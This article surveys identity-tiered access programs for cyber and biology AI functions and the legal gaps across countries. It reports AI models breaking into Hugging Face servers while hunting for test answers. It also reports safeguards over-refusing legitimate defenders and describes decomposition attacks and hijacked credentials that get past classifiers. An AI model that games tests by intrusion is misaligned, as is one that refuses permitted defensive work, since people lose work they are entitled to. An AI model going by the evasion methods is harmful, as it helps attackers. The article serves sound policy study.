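# Identity-tiered access to dangerous AI functions across legal jurisdictions

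## What identity-tiered access is, and the three legal orders it crosses

Identity-tiered access is a way of releasing an AI model. The company that runs the model blocks certain abilities for the general public and unlocks them, level by level, for people and organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic run such schemes for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also runs them for biology. The companies largely write the rules themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards against biological misuse, lists the lack of binding rules for verifying who gets access to models among the gaps that regulators have left.

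The provider is the company that decides who may use which of the model's functions. The user is the person or organization that sends the requests, and the victim is anyone a user harms with the model's help, usually someone who has no contract with the provider. A dual-use function is an ability that can be used for both protection and attack, such as designing biological molecules or writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Providers guard such functions with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A trusted access program relaxes these safeguards for users who have passed a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind of identity check that banks run on their clients. A tier is one level of such a program, with its own entry requirements and unlocked functions. At the lowest tier of Anthropic's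 *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, an independent researcher applies with a government photo ID, while the highest tier admits only organizations that test systems such as power grids.

### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Defenders and attackers ask for the same things, so refusing dangerous requests from everybody would be simpler for providers but would also block defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might type to repair the code or a thief might type to break in. Defenders often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and an attacker could use the same exploit.

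*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example of the same problem in biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Whether answering does harm depends on who asks and why, which a filter cannot reliably determine from the text alone. The filter may over-refuse and turn away the vaccine designer. It may also under-refuse and allow what Wybitul calls a decomposition attack, in which the attacker breaks one plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones and collects the answers.

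One alternative to identity checks is to let users explain themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this on 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the three models refused 12.2% of them overall and 30.5% of those containing words like "exploit" or "payload". When students added that they were authorized or on the defending team, the refusal rate rose from 11.6% to 21.8%. Removing those statements from the same set of tasks lowered it to 13.7%, though some of that drop may be chance, since the researchers reworded refused requests and a model's answers vary from one try to the next.

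The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the study tested models from 2024 and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. The result on authorization remains more relevant. Campbell and colleagues treat it as a failure of the models to take authorization seriously, but anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", and a model that believed this claim would also help people who lied. Verifying the claim requires evidence from outside the conversation, which an identity check is meant to supply.

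A more recent case shows how refusals can hinder legitimate security work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the provider. They did not then know who was behind the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that it was OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI staff had set them.

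Some users of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 find the blocks less crippling. They told CyberScoop that the safeguards hindered their defensive work but didn't meaningfully prevent it. However, at least one of the firms CyberScoop interviewed already belonged to OpenAI's trusted access program, so its experience is a poor guide to what users outside the program experience.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also makes a strategic argument against refusing everybody. It warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers can get similar abilities by using open-weight models, stealing a model, or building their own, while defenders who obey the rules go without. It proposes "differential access", which means promoting weak capabilities widely, managing access to stronger ones, and denying the strongest by default, except to a few selected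 defenders.

Wybitul points out that if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can decline and be refused as before. Asking for verification where the model now answers freely does burden users, but perhaps not much. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user.

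All this assumes that the check separates good users from bad ones, which is the weakest assumption. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse risky biology questions, recommends opening some of that material to verified scientists, but lists obstacles including shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight, and the difficulty of verifying both identity and intent. Proof of identity is weak evidence of what someone will do. Wybitul expects basic identity checks to work mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators, but a trail deters only people whom some authority can reach.

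### From structured access to Project Glasswing

Shevlane (2022) laid academic groundwork for identity-tiered access in *Structured Access*, arguing that developers should consider how people use a system as well as which information to publish. A model file is information that others can copy and alter, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it in limited ways without giving them the file. One of Shevlane's "procedural use controls" was vetting users, as OpenAI did early on when it offered GPT-3 through its own servers to users it had approved. Shevlane compared the idea to laboratories that make DNA to order and must screen what customers request. The scheme works only while the developer controls the file, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

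In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government ID from a supported country before giving them access to its more advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, the consultant Sean McHale likened this process to the know-your-customer rules for cryptocurrency. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called the process a "baby step" because criminals can hijack the credentials of someone who has passed.

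On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety framework, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). The Trusted Access pilot combined identity checks for individuals with an invitation-only route for teams that needed a more permissive model.

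Two months later, Anthropic offered narrower access, choosing the users itself where OpenAI had invited people to apply and show they qualified. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated April 7, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company would not release the model generally. Anthropic gave it to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, for defensive work.

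A week later, OpenAI drew the contrast itself, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also added access tiers, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at the top. That first version still went only to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers, so the difference was partly one of tone. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI wrote that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", and named Bank of America, Cisco and Goldman Sachs among the first participants.

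The two approaches have since converged. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, open to application, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

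Selective access has a commercial motive as well as a safety one. Axios observed that it lets both companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone. The risk can still be real, but this gives a provider a financial reason to admit large customers first.

### A tester in country B, a hospital in country C

Suppose a provider in the United States runs a model with strong cyber abilities. A penetration tester, someone clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, works for a small security firm in country B. The provider checks the firm and the tester, then unlocks exploit writing for the tester. Weeks later, somebody uses the tester's account to build an attack that shuts down a hospital in country C. It may have been the tester, a colleague who borrowed the login, or a thief who stole it. The hospital cannot tell which of them did it, and at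 first the provider may not know either.

The case is invented, but its parts are realistic. Anthropic's program has a tier meant for penetration testing firms. Logins leak, and Just Security noted that outsiders had got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Attacks also reach hospitals far from where they start. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the worm, a self-spreading program, that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 as it spread through more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide.

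Of the three states, the United States can forbid the access most directly, because the provider is there. In June 2026 it used an export-control directive, an order under the rules on what may leave the country, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interpreted the directive as a direct expression of the control Washington can exert over any AI company. Country B can prohibit the tester from using the service, or from doing that kind of work, because the tester lives under its law. Country C can make the intrusion a crime, but it has no direct means of closing an account that an American company opened for someone in country B.

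A state can read the logs only if the provider kept them. Some customers use zero data retention, which means the provider keeps neither their requests nor the model's answers. OpenAI warns that it may limit this option for its permissive models, and Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber program, with some exceptions for internal use. If the records exist, US courts can reach the company that holds them. Country B can search the tester's computers. Country C has whatever traces the attacker left on the hospital's machines, which may show how the attack worked but not who asked the model for it. Its police will need help from the United States or Country B to get other evidence.

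Punishment and compensation would involve three countries, because the tester is in country B, the damage and the witnesses are in country C, and the company most able to pay is in the United States. The provider may also have passed the cost to someone else by contract. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer agrees to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties when someone uses the access credentials in breach of the program's terms. A similar clause in the tester's contract would help the provider recover its losses from a small firm in country B, but would give the hospital no new claim.

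### Four tests

The example yields four tests for any such program: whether it admits legitimate users abroad, keeps hostile ones out, still works when different states issue conflicting orders, and leaves the victim a remedy.

The early record on admission was poor but then improved. At the start of June 2026, Chatham House listed mostly American Glasswing partners, along with British and European public bodies that had received or been promised access from one of the two companies, and described the rest of the world as excluded. The day before, Anthropic had announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Entry requirements can also exclude people unintentionally. Wybitul points out that biosafety certificates do not exist in every country, and suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get one. Even organizations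 that gain access may benefit little. Ee and Kraprayoon argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to turn model access into better defences.

Access programs can keep hostile users out only partly and for a limited time. Litan's point about hijacked credentials applies to any program that trusts an account after checking its owner. An attacker may also wait for an open-weight model and avoid the check. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore describe restricted access as a buffer that gives defenders time to repair software before the same ability spreads. By that standard, a program that lets some hostile users through can still be worth having if defenders use that time.

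The third test is harder to pass through good design, because the provider does not control the orders it receives. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide from July 1, after Washington had reversed itself. The tester in country B could lose a working tool and regain it within weeks, with no change in the tester's conduct. Records create another conflict, because a program that ties real names to requests carries a risk of surveillance, as Wybitul acknowledges. The record that would help country C find an attacker could also reveal to another government what a researcher has been working on.

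Designers of these programs have given the least attention to the victim's remedy. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* presents an economic model in which a bank and an attacker search the same software for flaws. The bank gets a head start, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to use the time well. Making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than full liability, because an attacker who expects fast repairs will hurry, and the extra spending on defence can then exceed the losses it prevents. Liability in that model motivates the party under attack, whereas the hospital in country C needs a defendant it can identify and a court that can make that defendant pay.

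## How the cyber programs admit users and what each tier unlocks

The tester in country B could apply to either of the two main cyber programs. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, all tiers offer the same models, but higher tiers allow riskier work. In OpenAI's Daybreak Access, the current form of Trusted Access for Cyber, the higher tier mainly adds newer and more permissive models. The rules change quickly. Anthropic's three tiers date from October 6, 2026, and the company has since revised the details. OpenAI introduced its two tiers in August, and by late November individuals could no longer apply for the upper one.

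### Anthropic's three tiers

Defense Access, the lowest tier in Anthropic's program, covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and writing exploits and other attack tools. A red team attacks systems with their owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems, and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access.

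If the tester's firm wants Red Team Access, an owner or administrator of its account applies for the whole firm through an online portal, giving its legal name, address and business registration number. The applicant needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm must also attest that it has security controls, including background checks, firm-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and phishing-resistant login.

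Next, the firm must prove that it does this work. An established firm needs only one item in its own name, which can be a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), a testing accreditation such as CREST, or full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams). A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can supply a recent client reference or redacted test report. The two-tester minimum excludes one-person companies from this route. For a firm abroad, the CVE credit is probably the easiest proof to get, because researchers can earn one wherever they live.

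In-house red teams have to prove more about their employer, for example with a current ISO 27001 security certificate or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. Like government red teams, they must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The evidence for the security controls is weaker because the firm vouches for them itself, although Anthropic's software enforces a few. The firm is also largely responsible for the individual testers. After approval, an administrator can add people without a new application, up to 75 in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. They must belong to the team named in the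 application and meet the security requirements, but Anthropic's instructions mention no identity check for each person. If the firm in country B hired the tester after its approval, Anthropic might know the tester only through the firm.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though in early December it warned that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. A firm that applies for Red Team Access and already qualifies for Defense Access gets that lower tier while it waits. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

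Approval alone would not let the tester work for clients. By default, the tiers cover only a member's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent research such as bug bounties. A firm that tests its customers' systems needs a second approval, which takes about another week. This is usually for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive finished work without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, and it can remove a member that serves customers without permission.

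After both approvals, an administrator still has to switch the access on for most business accounts, and the tester's requests may be blocked until then. In Anthropic's developer console, this means choosing a workspace (a separate area within the firm's account), adding the people who need access, and activating the tier there. Every administrator counts toward the seat limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the firm is back within it.

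Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to log in. Anyone who copies a key can use it. The two upper tiers already require members to turn keys off in the console. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days. After that, it will bar all keys and require a phishing-resistant login.

No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Under the earlier single-level rules, Anthropic wrote in an email published by Fintable (2026) that it would also keep blocking ransomware development whatever a user's status in the program. The email included a form for reporting permitted work that the classifiers had blocked by mistake, and Anthropic still tells members to expect some of these errors. Membership changes only the cyber safeguards,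 so a penetration tester in the highest tier faces the same biology filters as any other customer.

### From Project Glasswing to Specialized Access

Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the project, much as Ee and Kraprayoon did, as a way to give defenders time for repairs.

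In the same August announcement, Anthropic described a way to spread the model's benefits more widely. It considers direct access the riskiest kind because someone who can prompt the model can try to steer it toward an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or security alert has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanner that lists flaws in a customer's code with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and started working with security vendors to build the model into their tools.

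A hospital in country C could benefit from such a tool through its security vendor, without joining the program itself. Some risk remains because a suggested fix also shows where the flaw is. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could use it to find flaws in somebody else's code.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target for a decision. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems involved and explain what they need to do that Red Team Access does not allow. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. A grid operator in country C that wants Specialized Access to test its own network must therefore go through a review that involves a foreign government. Anthropic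 does not explain on its program page what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for teams doing advanced vulnerability research and attack testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to a general-purpose model, but the model can still refuse. Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

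To measure the difference, OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test around requests that Blue is not meant to unlock, so the 2.0% does not measure Blue's usefulness for everyday defence. The small increase suggests that removing a filter achieves little when the model behind it has learned to refuse. The test measured only how often the models complied, not how well their answers worked.

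One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts guarding stored passwords and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the older cyber model and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Either an authorized tester or a thief trying to take over accounts might need this program. OpenAI forbids credential theft at every tier, but in Red the model may no longer refuse such a request, so enforcement depends more on the admission check, monitoring and the contract.

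By late November, OpenAI listed fewer refusals under Blue only for older models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and required Red for the same benefit on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only organizations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. Most independent researchers therefore get reduced safeguards only on older models. Anthropic offers individuals its newest Mythos model, but only for the defensive work covered by its lowest tier.

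Even organizations already in Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI said in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, that it had trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

To begin the identity check for Blue, an individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the owner's identity at login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that the verification company Persona conducts the check, which includes a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

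OpenAI rejects passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager, because the credential must stay on a device it can't be copied from. It gave existing individual members until October 1 to comply, a month later than it first announced. Members who drop the protection can lose their approval and have to repeat the identity check. A thief can no longer get in with a stolen password alone, which partly addresses Litan's worry about hijacked credentials, but a verified member can still lend somebody the key.

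The identity check has also failed at least once. After correcting a technical fault in the verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts, apologized, and asked the members to apply again. On its help page, OpenAI does not say how many accounts lost access or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed the check.

Organizations apply through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, their planned work, and the account they will use, but its help page does not list accepted proofs as Anthropic does. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it wide discretion. It warns that a commercial contract does not guarantee admission.

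As at Anthropic, approval has no effect until an administrator acts. The owner of the firm's API account must turn on Blue or Red for a named project, and the change can take about 15 minutes to work. For most models, each request must then include a setting that names the tier. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, testers get the same refusals as everyone else unless they turn on a switch that is off by default. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses on an allowlist, so a thief with a copied API key would still need a way to send requests through the firm's network.

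OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, so the tester could presumably use Daybreak on a client's network. This is uncertain because OpenAI's help page also describes Daybreak as for "approved internal use only" and excludes customer-facing workflows. OpenAI forbids members from sharing or reselling their access. Security vendors have a separate route, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the program initially let vendors use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in the products and services they sell.

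Customers who buy through a cloud company still face these checks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, but their customers must apply to Anthropic for cyber access. Daybreak is available on Amazon's Bedrock service, but OpenAI has to approve the customer.

The table compares the two programs as they stood at the start of December 2026. The last column shows what the provider stores by default.

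| Program and tier | Who is verified | Where the access applies | What it unlocks | What the provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | A person, or an organization and its applicant | Personal account, or an organization's workspaces and roles | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Prompts and answers |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | An organization and its applicant, with proof of testing work | Workspaces or roles, up to 75 people | Penetration testing, exploits, attack tools | Prompts and answers |
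| Anthropic Specialized Access | An organization, with the US government involved in the review | Workspaces or roles, up to 25 people | Attack testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Prompts and answers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | A person with a hardware key, or an organization | Personal account, workspace roles or API projects | Fewer refusals on older general models | API prompts and answers, up to 30 days |
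| OpenAI Daybreak Red | An organization | Workspace roles or API projects | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | API prompts and answers, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | An organization in Red, with a separate approval | As for Red, with an allowlist of network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber | API prompts and answers, up to 30 days |

### What OpenAI's customers agree to

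An organization that applies to OpenAI also accepts an addendum to its ordinary contract. The August version, which still uses the name Trusted Access for Cyber, requires the customer to warrant that everything on the application form is true. The person who submits the form attests that they checked the answers with due diligence and have authority to sign, then completes a government ID check and supplies basic company details. Giving false answers is a material breach of the contract, and so is failing to tell OpenAI in writing when an answer stops being accurate.

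The customer may give access only to staff who need it for legitimate, defensive and authorized work. Forbidden uses include unauthorized access, data theft, and help to "sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors". A firm could therefore break the contract by working for a client that the firm's own government considers lawful, if the client is on a sanctions list that OpenAI applies. The addendum does not specify which countries' lists count.

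The customer is responsible for everything that happens through its approved logins and keys, and must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund or demand further documents at its sole discretion.

Like OpenAI's biology terms, the addendum requires the customer to cover what OpenAI owes third parties after a breach, including reasonable legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. The small firm in country B would probably have to pay even if a thief had used the tester's account, because the clause covers "any use" of the credentials in violation of the terms. Unlimited liability gives the firm a strong reason to protect its logins, but OpenAI can recover only what the firm and its insurer can pay, which may be little compared with the cost of a hospital shutdown.

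Government bodies that cannot legally give such an indemnity are exempt from the requirement. They have a separate version of the program for defensive work on an approved government mission or on protected infrastructure. Contractors can use it only for that work, and OpenAI bars offensive operations even for governments.

### Records as a condition of entry

A classifier that examines one request at a time may miss a decomposition attack spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the company's reason for storing data. It adds that attackers have stolen business customers' credentials, and that Anthropic could not easily detect such theft without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

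Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum retention period for prompts and answers from all Mythos and Fable models, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it is investigating a safety problem or is legally required to keep the data. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reported in June that Anthropic could keep an exchange for up to two years if a classifier flagged it as a possible violation.

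The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention from every member, on every model, unless Anthropic has excused the organization from retention for Fable or Mythos. Excused organizations can use the program with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Large companies in regulated industries seem most likely to benefit, since they were the main ones who told Anthropic that retention was difficult for them. The small firm in country B would probably have to accept retention, particularly for its client work. By default, the program also requires that people can review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic limits the program on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock does not yet support human review.

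OpenAI stores API prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, but Daybreak membership does not include it. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. It may instead store and read the exchanges that its classifiers flag, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

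OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both look for misuse across many requests while the content stays with the customer, or at least under the customer's encryption keys. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with OpenAI's system, which OpenAI was testing with early customers. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards less than two weeks later.

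With Private Safety Processing, zero-retention customers keep their prompts and answers on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated systems examine related exchanges together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the exchanges unless the customer shares them. The customer sees the full alert and can use it to appeal. OpenAI now requires Private Safety Processing in GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention.

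Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store activity data in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and Anthropic sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well when an outsider has stolen a login, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but less well when the customer is the attacker. The announcement does not describe what Anthropic would learn in that case. In early December the system was not yet generally available, so most members remained under ordinary retention.

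Customer-held storage would also change where the hospital's investigators could find the prompts. If the tester's firm used either system, the prompts would be in storage that the firm controlled, perhaps in country B, instead of at the American provider, and the firm could be the main suspect.

Eligible API customers can have OpenAI store their content in one of ten regions, including Europe, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Account details, billing records and usage data may still be stored elsewhere.

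### Refusals and missing numbers

Location can also affect admission. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region, but its help page does not name the regions. OpenAI also gives no details of the checks behind a failed identity verification, and its support staff cannot override the result. A rejected researcher might therefore never learn whether the problem was a blurred passport photo or the country that issued the passport.

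Anthropic gave more of its reasons in October, when it said it weighed the laws an organization works under, the risk that the model's abilities might reach others, and the chance that somebody could force the organization to give up its access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A good firm could therefore be turned down because of its government's powers or its client list. By early December Anthropic had removed this explanation from the program page, so it is unclear whether the same criteria still apply.

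Neither company's program pages give the number of applicants, approvals or refusals, in total or by country. Secure.com, a security company that Anthropic admitted, partly filled this gap by publishing what it called the first public map of how the industry uses this access, alongside *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. The map covers members but not refused applicants, so readers cannot use it to tell whether a firm in country B has a worse chance of admission than an equally qualified firm in the United States.

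## How the biology programs admit users

A virologist at a small private institute in country B would probably find it easier to apply to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI runs several biology programs, and in 2026 it opened its specialized life sciences model to eligible organizations worldwide. Anthropic started later and at first admitted only American organizations. Its product page doesn't list the countries it accepts now.

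### What OpenAI asks an institution to promise

Trusted Access for Biology Research lets approved organizations use OpenAI's general-purpose models for biology. The person who applies must give OpenAI a verifiable identity, prove that they belong to the organization, and have authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can demand more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

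The contract allows work such as vaccine development, genomics, laboratory support, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching, but a customer may do only what it described in its approved application. If the virologist's institute was approved for diagnostics and then moved into vaccine design, it would have to tell OpenAI in writing, as customers in the cyber program must.

OpenAI also wants the institution to guard against misuse by its own staff. The customer warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic insider-risk controls, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. OpenAI's examples of such controls are regular access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". This makes sense in biology, where the person best able to misuse a model may be a trained scientist with a legitimate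 job. OpenAI has only the institution's word for this, though. On the form, OpenAI tells customers to check the statements "that apply", so it is unclear whether it would turn away an institution that could not check them all.

The institution must report any known or suspected misuse, breach of the terms, or unauthorized access within 24 hours. A short deadline helps most when an outsider has stolen a login. It helps much less when the head of the laboratory is misusing the model, because the institution may not know or may prefer to stay quiet.

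The indemnity works much as it does in the cyber addendum, including the exemption for some government bodies. After a breach, a state university in country B might therefore owe OpenAI nothing, while the virologist's private institute in the same country would have to cover third parties' claims against the company.

### GPT-Rosalind opens to the rest of the world

OpenAI directs organizations that need its strongest biology abilities to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. When the model launched in April 2026, OpenAI reportedly limited it to qualified customers in the United States.

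That limit lasted only weeks. In late May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that selected US government bodies and "allied partners" with approved public health or biodefense missions could use the model. The announcement did not define "allied". The American partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine funder based in Oslo that was working on an Ebola outbreak at the time.

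On June 3 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to customers worldwide, and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk joined, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). On September 11 OpenAI updated *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) to announce that the research preview had ended and confirm that eligible organizations could get access "globally". In October the company added a plan under which it sponsors access for eligible university laboratories, according to its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

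The virologist's institute can therefore apply for GPT-Rosalind itself, and the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research do not restrict applicants by country. OpenAI decides what counts as "eligible", and being allowed to apply does not show how often it admits foreign institutes.

If the virologist is building something defensive, such as an early-warning system for outbreaks, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is a third option. It offers free use of the model to qualified applicants anywhere, including academic teams, nonprofits and smaller companies. Applicants must explain who will do the work, when and where, and what budget they need. They also fill in sections on responsible use and biosecurity, access controls, and their team's readiness. OpenAI does not give rejected applicants detailed feedback, but they can revise their proposals and reapply.

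OpenAI wants teams in the program to share findings early and gives priority to projects with a clear plan for distributing the results to the public, but it also asks teams how they will restrict access to the model. Open release is probably harmless for software that forecasts the spread of flu, but publishing a method that identifies dangerous mutations could pose much of the risk that the access controls were meant to contain.

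### Anthropic's biology classifier

Anthropic instead blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, so that people in other fields could use the model while its staff refined the filter. A weaker model usually answers blocked requests, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names Opus 4.8 as the fallback model at launch, and Opus 5 later replaced it.

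Together, Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists must have triggered them far more often. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter is a classifier that learns what to allow and block from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

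In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Students, clinicians and patients asking about lab results gained the most. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives a comparable figure for dangerous requests that the new filter misses, so the 85% shows that the model became more convenient, but not whether the change reduced safety.

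Fable still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. As a safety margin around these subjects, Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. In August it conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

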